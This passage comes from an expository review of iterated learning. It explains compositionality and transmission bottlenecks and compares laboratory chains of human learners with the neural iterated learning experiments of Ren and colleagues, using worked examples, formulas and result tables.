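# Iterated learning between neural speakers and listeners, compared with cultural transmission in humans

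## Iterated learning, signaling games and what counts as structure

Iterated learning is a process in which each learner acquires a behavior from the output of an earlier learner who acquired it the same way. Human language is the standard example, since children learn to talk from people who once learned it from others. Any changes a learner makes, by error or by generalizing too far, become part of the next learner's data, so a language can end up far from its starting point without anyone intending it. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, count birdsong as another example and treat iterated learning as a key mechanism of cultural evolution. Researchers have studied it with computer simulations, mathematical models and laboratory experiments in which chains of people pass on invented languages.

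More recently, researchers have run iterated learning with neural networks that also use the language to communicate. A pair of networks learns a code from the output of an earlier pair, then plays a game in which one network describes an object and the other has to pick it out. Researchers want to know when the networks settle on a shared and systematic way of naming things, and how much of the result comes from how networks learn and how much from the reward in the game.

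### The first simulations

The linguist James Hurford did the founding computational work, and in the late 1990s Simon Kirby and others applied the approach to the puzzle of how compositionality originated. A language is compositional when the meaning of an expression follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, gives the example "cyan pentagon", which does not occur in the books that Google has indexed, yet any English speaker understands it.

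The simulations held biology fixed and let only the language change, so natural selection for better communicators cannot explain the compositional structure that emerged in them. In each simulation, an agent learned to pair signals, usually strings of letters, with meanings by observing a sample of another agent's signals. It then produced signals of its own, which became the training data for the next agent. Each round of new learners is a generation. The first agents learned from random pairings of signal and meaning, but the languages became compositional over the generations, whether the agents learned with small neural networks, stored examples or explicit grammar induction.

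### Four objects, four messages

*Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) explains its experiments using a small world that contains a blue box, a red box, a blue circle and a red circle. The available messages are aa, ab, ba and bb. The paper's definitions follow *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (2015). A language here is a mapping from meanings to messages. Each of the four objects can take any of the four messages, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 languages.

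Four of them are degenerate: they have one message for everything. At the other end, 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 languages are unambiguous, with a different message for each object. Of these, 8 are compositional, meaning that one letter stands for the color and the other for the shape. The number 8 comes from three free choices with two options each: which position carries the color, which letter means blue, and which letter means box. One such language is

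- blue box aa, red box ba, blue circle ab, red circle bb.

The other 16 unambiguous languages are holistic. They have a distinct message for each object but no full system behind the messages. An example is

- blue box ba, red box aa, blue circle ab, red circle bb.

The remaining 228 languages use the same message for some objects but not for all of them. One such language uses aa for both blue objects and bb for both red ones, so its messages distinguish color but not shape. Expressivity is the degree to which a language gives different meanings different messages. It is lowest in the degenerate languages, highest in the 24 unambiguous ones, and intermediate in the color-only language.

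The holistic example is partly regular, despite its label. Its second letter is always a for boxes and b for circles. Only the first letter is irregular, since b means blue on a box and red on a circle. All 16 holistic languages in this world are regular in one letter and irregular in the other, because four objects and four messages don't allow anything less regular. Smith, Tamariz and Kirby (2013) noticed this problem in *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity*, which uses the same space of 256 languages. They required the first letter to carry the first attribute, so they count only 4 languages as compositional.

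### The transmission bottleneck

Suppose a new learner sees three of the four pairs and has to work out the message for the red circle. In the compositional language it sees aa for the blue box, ba for the red box and ab for the blue circle. Red goes with b in first position and circle with b in second position, so the red circle should be bb, and it is. In the holistic language the same three objects come with ba, aa and ab. The same reasoning now gives a for red and b for circle, hence ab, which is already the message for the blue circle. The learner hands on a language that has lost a distinction. (A learner that insisted on a fresh message for every object would find bb by elimination, but only because this world has no spare messages.)

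A transmission bottleneck is any limit on how much of the language a new generation takes in. In the early simulations, learners saw only some of the meaning-signal pairs and had to produce signals for all the meanings. With neural networks, an experimenter can also stop training before the network has copied everything. Ren and colleagues used this method in place of the older kind of bottleneck.

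Smith, Kirby and Brighton (2003), in *Iterated Learning*, turned the effect of missing examples into a calculation. In its simplest case there are N equally likely objects, one for every combination of F attributes with V values each, and the learner hears R randomly chosen objects named. A learner of a holistic language can reproduce a message only after hearing it, which has happened with probability

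1 − (1 − 1/N)^R.

A learner of a compositional language needs only to have heard each of the object's attribute values somewhere, in any combination, and the probability of that is

[1 − (1 − 1/V)^R]^F.

With eight colors, eight shapes and 32 namings, the first formula gives 0.40 and the second 0.97, so the learner could name about 25 of the 64 objects in the holistic language and about 62 in the compositional one. The second formula assumes a learner that generalizes as well as possible, so it gives an upper limit on the compositional language's advantage.

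The same authors then simulated chains of small networks that named objects with three attributes of five values each. Without a bottleneck, most of 1,000 runs ended in a holistic language. When each learner heard names for only about 40 percent of the objects, highly compositional languages were frequent after 50 generations, especially when the objects shared many attribute values. The plotted comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the bottleneck, because the runs without one used worlds with few objects and the runs with one used worlds with many.

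However, a degenerate language passes through a bottleneck more easily, because a single example teaches all of it. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* relays an argument by Cornish that every simulation in which compositionality emerged had made degenerate languages impossible to learn. Nobody can make them impossible for people to learn, and in the first laboratory chains with human learners, the languages lost most of their distinctions within a few generations. Something other than ease of learning has to keep a language expressive, and the obvious candidate is its use in communication.

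### The signaling game

Philosophers already had a model of communication from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which took up the old problem of how words could get their meanings by agreement when nobody yet has a language to agree in. Bertrand Russell had found it hard to imagine a parliament of speechless elders agreeing to call a cow a cow, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). Lewis's solution requires no agreement. He defines a convention as a regularity that solves a coordination problem, where people gain by matching one another and more than one way of matching would work. Driving on the right is an example, since driving on the left would work as well. Lewis's account is arguably still the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026).

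*Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) describes the signaling game that Lewis used for language. Nature picks a state of the world. A speaker observes it and sends a signal, and a listener who sees only the signal chooses an act. Each state has exactly one right act, and both players get 1 if the listener chooses it and 0 otherwise. When the players are neural networks, the state is an object, and both are rewarded when the listener identifies the object the speaker meant. A referential game is the variant in which the listener picks from a set of candidates.

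When all four objects in the miniature world are candidates, players with an unambiguous language can win every round. With a color-only language they win half, because the listener has to guess the shape, and with a degenerate language they win a quarter. The game therefore penalizes ambiguity, but how heavily depends on the number of candidates. If the listener sees only the target and one other object chosen at random, players with the color-only language win five rounds in six, because the two objects share a color only a third of the time, and even then a guess is right half the time. A game with few candidates thus puts weak pressure on a language to become fully expressive.

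The signals in Lewis's game have no meaning of their own. If the signals in a perfect code are shuffled and the listener adjusts to match, the result is an equally perfect code. Skyrms adds that even in this very simple game, players with shared interests can fail to reach a perfect code. With two equally likely states, the standard equations for evolution by differential success carry almost every starting population to a perfect code. With three states, some populations settle on a code in which the speaker uses one signal for two states and no small change by either side improves communication.

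### Two ways to train a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them in many small steps. The speaker network receives an object and returns probabilities for messages, computed letter by letter. For the blue box, the probability of the message "ba" is the probability that the first letter is b, times the probability that the second is a given that the first is b. The listener network receives the message and the candidate objects, and returns a probability for each candidate.

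Supervised learning requires a teacher's answer. The experimenter shows the speaker a blue box together with the correct message, say aa, and changes the weights to make aa more probable. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct message. A new speaker that spreads its probability evenly over four messages has a loss of −ln 0.25 = 1.39. Once it gives aa a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The speaker learns to copy the teacher's messages, which is the natural way to pass a language from one generation of networks to the next.

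Reinforcement learning has no answer to copy, only a reward. The usual method in these experiments is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The speaker draws a message at random according to its current probabilities, the listener draws a candidate in the same way, and if the choice is right both networks become more likely to do again what they just did. For the speaker, with x for the object, m for the message and R for the reward, the weights move in the direction

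E[R · ∇ log p(m | x)] + λ · ∇H.

∇ is the change in the weights that most increases the expression after it, and E is the average over many rounds. If R = 1, the message just sent becomes more probable, and if R = 0, the first term is zero and the speaker learns nothing from the round. H is the entropy of the speaker's probabilities, which is large when they are spread out. The second term slightly rewards the speaker for spreading probability over several messages, so that it does not stop exploring too soon.

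The letters inside the message do not appear in the formula. If two networks have mastered the compositional language above, and we swap aa and ba in both what the speaker sends and how the listener interprets it, the result is exactly the holistic language above. Every reward stays the same, so REINFORCE does not push the networks from one language toward the other. Ren and colleagues also assume that performance in the game does not favor one degree of structure over another.

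This argument concerns only the reward. A network uses the same weights to compute its messages for all objects, so a training step that makes aa more probable for the blue box also shifts its message probabilities for the blue circle. Some codes may therefore be quicker to reach. A tendency to learn some languages faster or more accurately than others is called a learning bias, and a lookup table with a separate entry for every object would have none.

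In the miniature world, a third of the unambiguous languages are compositional, so a pair of networks with no bias would land on a compositional code fairly often. That share falls sharply as the world grows. For eight colors, eight shapes and two-letter messages from an eight-letter alphabet, the formulas of Ren and colleagues give about 3.3 billion compositional languages among about 10^89 unambiguous ones. If networks arrive at a systematic code in a world of that size, something other than the reward has favored it. Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Emergent communication and learning pressures in language models*, review the wider research on networks that develop their own codes. These networks start from random weights with communicative success as their main guide, and at first their languages lacked many of the properties of human ones.

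### Measuring structure

In larger worlds, researchers need a numerical measure of how systematic a language is. The most common one is topographic similarity, which Ren and colleagues call topological similarity. It is the correlation, over all pairs of meanings, between how far apart two meanings are and how far apart their messages are. It is used because similar things have similar names in a systematic language. Smith, Kirby and Brighton already used it in their simulations. They measured the distance between meanings as the number of attributes that differ, and the distance between messages as the number of single-letter edits (replacements, insertions or deletions) needed to turn one into the other.

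The four objects form six pairs. The table gives the distances for the two example languages and for the color-only language, which uses aa for blue and bb for red.

| Pair of objects | Meanings | Compositional | Holistic | Color only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue box, red box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| blue box, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| blue box, red circle | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| red box, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
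| red box, red circle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| blue circle, red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The compositional column is identical to the column of meanings, so the correlation is 1. For the holistic language, both columns average 4/3. The products of their deviations from that average sum to −2/3 over the six rows, and the squared deviations in each column sum to 4/3, so the correlation is (−2/3)/(4/3) = −0.5. Ren and colleagues give 0.5 for this language in their appendix, apparently because they dropped the minus sign. Using their distance between objects, the negative cosine similarity, gives the same result, because in this world it rises by the same amount with each attribute that differs.

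All 16 holistic languages score −0.5. Only two pairs of objects differ in both attributes, and only two pairs of messages, aa with bb and ab with ba, are two edits apart. If one of those object pairs gets one of those message pairs, the other object pair gets the other message pair, and the language is compositional. Otherwise, objects that differ in both attributes have messages only one edit apart. An unambiguous language in this world can therefore score only 1 or −0.5, and the average over all 24 is exactly 0. Larger worlds allow scores in between, and Smith, Kirby and Brighton put a typical holistic language at about 0.

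Topographic similarity has known weaknesses. The color-only language scores 0.5, far above every holistic language, although it has the same message for a box and a circle of the same color. For a degenerate language the correlation is undefined, because all the message distances are 0. A high score therefore means little unless we also know how well the agents do in the game. Galke and Raviv point out that the measure can also miss compositional structure when a language has several messages for the same meaning. They attribute to this flaw an earlier, much-discussed finding that the compositionality of a network's code was unrelated to how well the network generalized. The measure is also of little use for color names, because a color has no separate attributes for a message to describe. For color names, researchers instead measure how close a naming system comes to the best accuracy possible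 for its complexity, and how much two naming systems differ.

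## Chains of human learners in the laboratory

Programmers chose how the agents in the early simulations learned, so it remained unclear whether people would change a language in the same way. The linguist Derek Bickerton compared the approach to looking for lost car keys where the street lamps are. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) replied with an experiment that replaced the simulated agents with people.

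Their method, the diffusion chain, is the laboratory form of iterated learning and dates back to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's work in 1932. Shortly before the language experiment, another team ran diffusion chains with chimpanzees and children, who faithfully passed on one of two ways to open a puzzle box. Structure can't develop gradually when there are only two possible behaviors, though, and a language of many words leaves more room for change.

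### Twenty-seven moving shapes

Kirby and colleagues ran four chains of ten people. Participants learned typed words for 27 pictures, each showing a square, circle or triangle in black, blue or red, with an arrow showing whether it moved horizontally, bounced or spiraled. Each chain started with its own language of random strings, two to four syllables long. Each participant saw 14 of the pictures with their words, six times each, and then typed a word for each of the 27. Those 27 answers became the next participant's language, and that person again saw a random 14 of them.

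The instructions described the words as an alien language. Participants did not know that the words came from an earlier participant, and many did not notice that the test contained new pictures. They were trying to copy the language, so any improvement was unintended.

Transmission error is the average difference between a participant's words and the previous participant's words for the same pictures:

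E = (1/27) · Σ (edits between the two words for a picture ÷ length of the longer word).

The edits are the same single-letter changes as in topographic similarity, and the error is summed over the 27 pictures. Typing "tupim" where the previous participant typed "tupin" counts as 1/5 = 0.2. Typing "poi" for "tuge" counts as 1, because the words have no letter in common. If the language were random, even a participant with a perfect memory would make a large error on the 13 unseen pictures.

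Between the first and last generations, the error fell by 0.75 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some late participants reproduced all 27 of their predecessor's words exactly, including those for the 13 pictures they had never seen labeled. The researchers measured structure with a version of topographic similarity. They computed the correlation, reassigned the words to the pictures at random 1,000 times, and counted how many standard deviations the real correlation lay above the average random one. This score rose by 5.6 on average.

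Kirby recalls that the simulations had led the researchers to expect compositional languages, but participants dropped words instead. The table gives the number of different words in selected generations of this experiment and of a second one, in which the researchers filtered out ambiguous words.

| Chain | Start | Gen. 1 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 5 | Gen. 7 | Gen. 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, 1 | 27 | 17 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
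| No filter, 2 | 27 | 17 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| No filter, 3 | 27 | 24 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No filter, 4 | 27 | 23 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Filter, 1 | 27 | 23 | 17 | 21 | 21 | 16 |
| Filter, 2 | 27 | 26 | 10 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Filter, 3 | 27 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 16 | 12 |
| Filter, 4 | 27 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 23 | 23 |

By generation 4 of one unfiltered chain, "tuge" had become the word for everything that moved horizontally, while the other words still followed no clear pattern. By generation 6, "poi" meant most spiraling things, but blue spiraling triangles and squares were "tupin" and red ones "tupim". A generation later only two exceptions remained, the blue spiraling triangle and the red spiraling square. From generation 8 to the end of the chain, all horizontal movers were "tuge", all spiraling things were "poi", and the word for a bouncing thing depended on its shape.

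Probability explains much of this. A word that belongs to a single picture reaches the next learner with probability 14/27, or 52 percent. A word for three pictures fails to appear only if all three are among the 13 pictures held back, which has probability (13 · 12 · 11)/(27 · 26 · 25), or 10 percent. For a word like "tuge", which covers nine pictures, the chance is below 1 in 6,000. Merging words makes them more likely to be passed on, but learners can extend a word correctly to pictures they have not seen only when similar pictures share it. If one word meant both a black spiraling triangle and a red bouncing square, a learner would have to see both pairings to know it.

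All four chains eventually lost their color distinctions. One participant concluded afterwards that "color is not important to these aliens". Kirby and colleagues connect this to the shape bias, people's expectation that a new word refers to a thing's shape rather than its color or texture. The surviving distinctions would then reflect what the learners found most natural to name. The researchers also point out that ordinary nouns leave much unspecified, since only proper names pick out one individual. But a language with two words for 27 scenes would be of little use for telling those scenes apart.

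### Filtering out ambiguous words

The second experiment changed one step. If several of the pictures chosen for training had the same word, the researchers kept one of them at random and withheld the others. Participants could still use a word for several pictures in their answers, but the next participant never saw it used that way. To the participants, the task was the same as before.

This time the chains ended with between 12 and 23 words. Transmission error fell by 0.43, a smaller drop than without the filter, and the structure score rose by 6.8 on average, although the chains differed a good deal. By about generation 6, the words in one chain had three parts, for color, shape and motion in that order. Carr, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open-Ended, Continuous World*, report, for example, that words for blue things began with "l"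 and words for spiraling things ended in "pilu". In generation 9 only one word was irregular, "renana" for a bouncing red circle. With three colors, three shapes and three motions, a participant who knows nine parts and their order can name all 27 pictures.

Even with the filter, three of the four chains ended with 16 words or fewer for 27 pictures, so their languages were still ambiguous. The three-part language is therefore the clearest case but not a typical one.

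Four chains are also a small sample. Beckner, Pierrehumbert and Hay (2017), in *The emergence of linguistic structure in an online iterated learning task*, reanalyzed the data and found that compositionality rose and then apparently fell, which they attributed to chance in a small dataset. They then ran 24 chains of ten generations online. The languages again became more compositional, leveling off before the tenth generation, and systematic parts appeared earlier for some features of the pictures than for others. Chance may not explain every late decline, though. Kempe, Gauvrit and colleagues (2021), in *Amount of Learning and Signal Stability Modulate Emergence of Structure and Iconicity*, found a similar rise and fall in chains that used sequences of sounds or visual signals instead of letters. They suggest that these unfamiliar signals did not yet have stable units from which learners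 could build.

### Pairs who have to understand each other

Having an experimenter delete ambiguous words is a poor substitute for having a listener who fails to understand them. In 2015, Kirby, Tamariz, Cornish and Smith therefore replaced this filter with a communication game. The same paper supplied the definitions of degenerate, holistic and compositional languages.

In the design Kirby describes, each generation was a pair of participants who learned the same language and then played a referential game over networked computers, taking turns as speaker and listener. They named 12 scenes, made from three shapes and four textures. The first pair learned random words for the scenes, and each later pair learned the words that one member of the previous pair had last used for each scene.

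Compositional languages emerged in these chains, with a prefix for the shape and a suffix for the texture, or the reverse. Learners then needed only seven parts instead of 12 separate words. For comparison, the researchers had other pairs play for the whole experiment without being replaced. Their random starting language hardly changed. It already had a different word for every scene, and two people who have memorized 12 words gain nothing by making them regular.

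Kirby and his co-authors conclude that compositional structure needs pressure from both learning and communication. Learning favors simple languages, at the extreme a degenerate one. Communication favors expressive languages, but two experienced partners can be perfectly expressive with 12 unrelated words. When new people have to learn a language and also use it to tell things apart, a compositional language is the simplest one that lets them do both.

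The experiments behind this conclusion differ in more than whether participants communicated. The 2008 participants who learned without communicating had 27 pictures and saw words for only half of them. The 2015 participants had 12 scenes and, as Kempe and colleagues note, saw the words for all of them. Their transmission bottleneck therefore came from limited memory and practice, which is closer to stopping a neural network's training early than to withholding examples from it.

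### What the participants bring with them

Every participant in these experiments already spoke a compositional language, and its habits could have influenced the results. Kirby and colleagues reply that the same kind of participant produced ambiguous words in one experiment and three-part words in the other, so the languages cannot be a simple copy of what people already speak. But English speakers may still fall back on familiar ways of building words once a filter or a partner makes ambiguous words fail.

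The 2015 paper offers a stronger reply with a simulation, which put agents without any previous language through all the conditions in the same miniature world of four objects and four messages. The agents preferred languages with short descriptions, which made degenerate languages the simplest, holistic ones the most complex, and compositional ones intermediate. When they communicated, they also avoided messages that would not single out the intended object. Learning alone led to degenerate languages, and communication alone to holistic ones. Compositional languages emerged only when the agents did both. The built-in preference favored degenerate languages over compositional ones, so the simulation was not simply programmed to produce compositional languages. It does not show whether the human participants had the same preference, or whether that preference would have been enough without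 their experience of language.

Kempe and colleagues also caution that people who can read already know the letters and the usual ways of combining them, so experiments with typed letter strings may overestimate how easily structure emerges.

Gestures avoid this difficulty. In an experiment Kirby reports, hearing people first improvised gestures for 16 animations of a ball that slid, spun, rolled or jittered along one of four paths. They almost always showed the manner of movement and the path at the same time. New participants then learned the gestures from recordings and passed them on. In some chains, people came to use separate gestures for manner and then path, and reused them across animations. Later groups of children who learned Nicaraguan Sign Language, which emerged when schools brought deaf children together, separated manner and path in a similar way.

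### Triangles without ready-made categories

The experimenters built all the pictures described so far from a grid of three separate features (shape, color and motion) with three clear values each, and participants may have copied that grid into their words. Chains in which people divide up the range of colors avoid the grid, but the experimenters fixed the number of words in advance. Carr and colleagues asked whether structure would emerge if nobody supplied the categories.

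The stimuli were triangles made from three random points in a square, with a dot on one corner. About 6 × 10^15 such triangles are possible. Each participant learned words for 48 triangles and then named 96 that were not in their training set. Half of these 96 were the same for everybody, which allowed comparison across generations. The other half, with the words the participant gave them, became the training set for the next person.

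In four chains of ten participants who only learned and recalled the words, the 48 starting words shrank to six or seven in three chains and to a single word, "mika", in the fourth. The remaining words mostly referred to groups of similar-looking triangles. In one chain, words beginning with "kazi" meant extremely thin triangles and "muaki" meant smaller, more open ones. Learners can therefore create categories that the experimenter did not supply, but they still lose most of the distinctions.

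Carr and colleagues also tested whether there was any structure inside the words. The usual score rises both when similar things share one word, as in the "tuge" language, and when they have different words with parts in common. To separate the two, they kept triangles with the same word grouped together and shuffled only which word went with which group. If the real language scored higher than the shuffled ones, the difference had to come from resemblances between the words. The learning-only chains showed no structure of this kind.

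A second experiment again tried to force expressivity artificially. Participants could use a word for no more than three of the triangles that went to the next generation, which guaranteed at least 16 different words. The words stayed numerous but did not develop internal structure, and participants struggled to settle on stable categories. Transmission error fell only from 0.80 to 0.66. The filter's earlier success with the moving shapes may therefore have depended on their tidy grid. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods also differ. They told participants outright that they had used a word too often, whereas the 2008 filter was hidden from participants and left only one picture per word.

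In the last experiment, pairs learned the language and then played a referential game with six triangles to choose from. Transmission error fell from 0.80 to 0.50, and words developed internal structure in two of the four chains. In one of them, nearly all words in generation 6 combined two or three of the units "ba", "da", "fa", "ma" and "piku". A single "piku" usually meant a small or rather thin triangle, and the three thinnest triangles were "pikupiku". Other parts had no clear meaning, and every rule had exceptions.

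Communication thus produced structure inside the words where the artificial limit had not, but only in half the chains, and that structure began to fade after generation 6 at the latest. The game was also hard. The best pair made 46 correct choices out of 96, where guessing would give 16. Carr and colleagues compare the outcome to the vocabulary of natural languages, where words such as "sneeze", "sniff" and "snout" share a sound and part of their meaning without following a strict rule. A fully compositional language like the ones from the 12 scenes may develop more easily when the things to be named already fall into clear categories.

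### Old partners and newcomers

In *The Cultural Evolution of Human Communication Systems in Different Sized Populations*, Fay and Ellison (2013) found that drawings became harder for outsiders the longer people used them, which is evidence that learning does not always shape languages in favor of the learner. The drawings came from a game like Pictionary, in which groups of two or eight people drew concepts such as "museum" for one another without words. Over dozens of games the drawings became much simpler. In one pair, a theater with a stage, curtains, actors and an audience ended up as a line and two circles.

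Fay and Ellison showed newcomers either early or late drawings and analyzed results from 78 people. Newcomers shown late drawings guessed the meanings less accurately and needed more attempts to learn them than those shown early ones (4.3 versus 3.6 for drawings from pairs, and 3.9 versus 3.5 for drawings from groups of eight). But once they had learned the drawings, they reproduced them faster and more accurately. Fay and Ellison conclude that usability, meaning efficient production and faithful copying, outweighs learnability.

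The conflict with the chain experiments comes partly from the choice of measure. Transmission error measures how faithfully people reproduce a language, and Fay and Ellison count faithful reproduction as usability. By that standard the late drawings had improved, just as the typed words had. The drawings did become harder to recognize at first sight, but nobody could ever have recognized random strings of syllables that way. The groups who simplified the drawings also never had to teach them to anyone. Like the 2015 pairs who were never replaced, they developed signs that suited the people who already knew them.

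*Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission* (Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari, 2019) presents a more direct challenge. Groups of four people talked in changing pairs and had more and more things to name. Nobody new joined, yet the groups converged on shared, compositional vocabularies. Raviv and colleagues accept that structure requires both simplicity and expressivity, but object that the 2015 experiment tied simplicity too closely to new learners. Two people can memorize names for 12 fixed scenes, but people who have to agree with several partners on names for a growing list of things cannot easily memorize them all. Even isolated pairs sometimes develop compositional codes, as 12 percent did in an earlier study that Raviv and colleagues cite, where pairs communicated with strings of consonants.

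Smith, a co-author of both the 2008 and 2015 experiments, accepts in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* (2018) that learning and use are harder to separate than the original design implied. In the 2015 simulation, communication alone could produce compositional languages if the agents had seen little of the language beforehand, or if only their last few exchanges influenced them. Winters, Kirby and Smith later confirmed this prediction with people. Pairs with minimal training reorganized the language while they talked, and the resulting system depended on which distinctions the game required. Speakers who have had little chance to memorize a language thus face much the same pressure for simplicity as new learners, even when no new learners replace them.

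## Neural iterated learning in an object-naming game

Participants in the laboratory chains brought habits from a compositional language, but neural networks that start from random weights have none. Researchers therefore could not assume that networks find systematic languages easier to learn, and iterated learning needs some such preference to amplify. Ren and colleagues tested for this preference before building an algorithm around it, neural iterated learning (NIL), which later researchers have repeatedly adapted.

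### The agents and the game

The objects are the 64 combinations of eight colors and eight shapes. A network receives each object as 16 numbers, eight for color and eight for shape. In each group of eight, one number is 1, marking the object's color or shape, and the rest are 0. In most of the experiments, messages are two letters long and use an alphabet of at least eight letters.

The speaker turns the 16 numbers into an internal code, from which an LSTM produces the message letter by letter. An LSTM is a network that processes a sequence one element at a time and keeps a memory of earlier elements. The listener reads the message with its own LSTM and encodes each candidate object separately. It scores each candidate by the dot product of the message's code and the candidate's code (the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers), and higher-scoring candidates get higher probabilities.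 Both networks are small, with 128 units in each hidden layer.

In each round the speaker sees only the target. The listener sees the message and a shuffled set of 2 to 30 candidates, depending on the experiment. Both networks learn from the game's reward with REINFORCE.

### One generation, step by step

The first speaker learns from random messages. After that, every generation follows the same course.

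1. The experimenters discard both networks and start a new speaker and a new listener with random weights.
2. In the learning phase, the new speaker trains on object-message pairs from the previous speaker. This is supervised learning, and it stops after a fixed number of rounds. The new listener then learns to understand the new speaker by playing the game while the speaker's weights stay fixed.
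3. In the interaction phase, the two networks play together and both learn from the reward. This lasts 4,000 rounds in the main comparison.
4. In the transmission phase, the speaker names the objects, and the experimenters save the pairs as training data for the next speaker.

Only these recorded messages pass from one generation to the next. The old listener affects its successors indirectly, by influencing the speaker's messages during the game. The 2015 experiment with human pairs had much the same design, except that the people took turns as speaker and listener, while each network keeps one role.

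### Why networks learn systematic languages faster

To test whether compositional languages are easier to learn, Ren and colleagues trained new speakers and listeners separately on ready-made languages. One was perfectly compositional, with a topographic similarity of 1. Another had the same messages shuffled among the objects, which lowered the score to 0.21, and the rest came from intermediate stages of NIL runs. The higher the score, the faster speakers learned to reproduce the messages and listeners learned to pick the right objects.

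The miniature world of four objects helps to explain this. The message for the blue circle is ab in both the compositional and the holistic example. A training step on this pair shifts the speaker's weights to make a more likely as the first letter. Similar objects pass through the same weights, so a also becomes more likely as the first letter for the blue box and the red circle, which each share one attribute with the blue circle. In the compositional language the blue box is aa and the red circle is bb, so the step helps with the blue box and hurts with the red circle. In the holistic language they are ba and bb, so the step hurts with both.

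The same thing happens with every object in the holistic language. Any two objects that share just a color or just a shape have different first letters, so each example pushes both of its neighbors toward the wrong first letter. The second letter follows the same rule in both languages, so it makes no difference.

With enough training, a speaker overcomes this interference and copies an unsystematic language too. Ren and colleagues tracked the topographic similarity of a speaker's own messages while it learned such a language. The score rose above that of the training data, then fell back to the same level as the speaker memorized the irregular messages. If training stops before the score falls back, the speaker uses a slightly more systematic language than the one it was learning. The next speaker learns from this language and also stops early, so small gains accumulate.

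If ρ stands for topographic similarity and Dᵢ for the training data of generation i, the claim is that, on average,

E[ρ(Dᵢ₊₁)] ≥ E[ρ(Dᵢ)].

The argument assumes that early stopping raises ρ in the learning phase, and that the game and the recording of messages leave ρ unchanged. Ren and colleagues concede that the first assumption is not strictly guaranteed and depends on a well-chosen stopping time. For simpler learners, mathematicians can prove which patterns survive repeated transmission.

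Early stopping alone would not be enough because ambiguous languages are also easy to learn. The algorithm relies on the interaction phase to remove them. To make that removal harder, Ren and colleagues taught every new speaker a language with the same message for every object before it saw its real training data. In another test, more than half of the training pairs also came from such a language. In both cases, the final languages were still far more systematic than those of networks that were never reset.

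The assumption that the game leaves topographic similarity unchanged held less well. When the experimenters skipped the listener's separate training, the speaker's score dropped at the start of the interaction phase. An untrained listener chooses more or less at random, so the early rewards probably disturb the messages the speaker has just learned.

### How long to train the speaker

Ren and colleagues ran NIL for 80 generations and varied only how long each new speaker trained on its predecessor's messages. The table gives the share of rounds won in the last ten generations and the topographic similarity in the first and last ten.

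| Training rounds | Rounds won | Similarity, first 10 generations | Similarity, last 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 800 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 3,000 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 8,000 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

After 100 rounds a speaker has learned almost nothing from its predecessor, so each generation has to invent a language nearly from scratch, and these networks did not learn to play the game well. After 8,000 rounds a speaker has copied many of the irregular messages along with the regular ones, and each generation improves the language less.

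Too little training did more harm than too much. Four times the best amount lowered the final score by 0.10, while a twentieth of it eliminated the effect. A speaker that copied perfectly would pass the language on unchanged, so the score of 0.84 after 8,000 rounds also means that either copying was still imperfect or the game itself was adding some structure. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

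In one of the final languages, which scored 0.93, the first letter gives the color and the second the shape, much like an English adjective and noun. Messages for blue things begin with a and those for green things with e, while messages for boxes end in a and those for circles in b. Of the 64 messages, 61 follow this system. The green triangle has the same message as the green circle, and the messages for the yellow star and the red capsule are swapped. The most regular human language from 2008 had one exception among its 27 words.

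Networks that were never reset ended with a language that scored 0.23. It has only 44 different messages for the 64 objects, although Ren and colleagues describe it as almost unambiguous. The brown circle, star, diamond and capsule, for example, are all called db. The language does have some structure, since the messages for seven of the eight red objects end in g. Networks using a language like this can still win nearly every round if the listener has few candidates to choose from.

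NIL also worked with larger message spaces, though less well. With two-letter messages, the final score fell from 0.99 with an eight-letter alphabet to 0.79 with a 72-letter alphabet. With three-letter messages, it stayed between 0.71 and 0.83. Without resets, the score was about 0.3.

### Which network has to be replaced

Ren and colleagues also held some objects back during training, then tested whether the agents could communicate about them. They compared NIL with versions that replaced only one of the networks or neither.

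| Networks replaced each generation | 8 unseen objects | 16 unseen objects | 32 unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Listener only | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Speaker only | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

All four versions won at least 94 percent of rounds with the objects they had trained on, so they differ only on new objects. Replacing the speaker matters most, as expected from the mechanism, because the speaker is the network that learns from recorded messages and stops training early.

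Still, replacing the speaker alone was much less effective than replacing both when half of the objects were missing. A listener that stays on has already adapted to the old messages, and it may reward each new speaker for returning to them. Ren and colleagues leave the question open, noting that the two networks' contributions are hard to compare because one learns by copying and the other from reward.

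### Stopping early and hiding examples

A NIL speaker sees messages for all the objects in the game but stops learning before it has mastered them. This works differently from withholding words, as the experimenters did in the first human chains.

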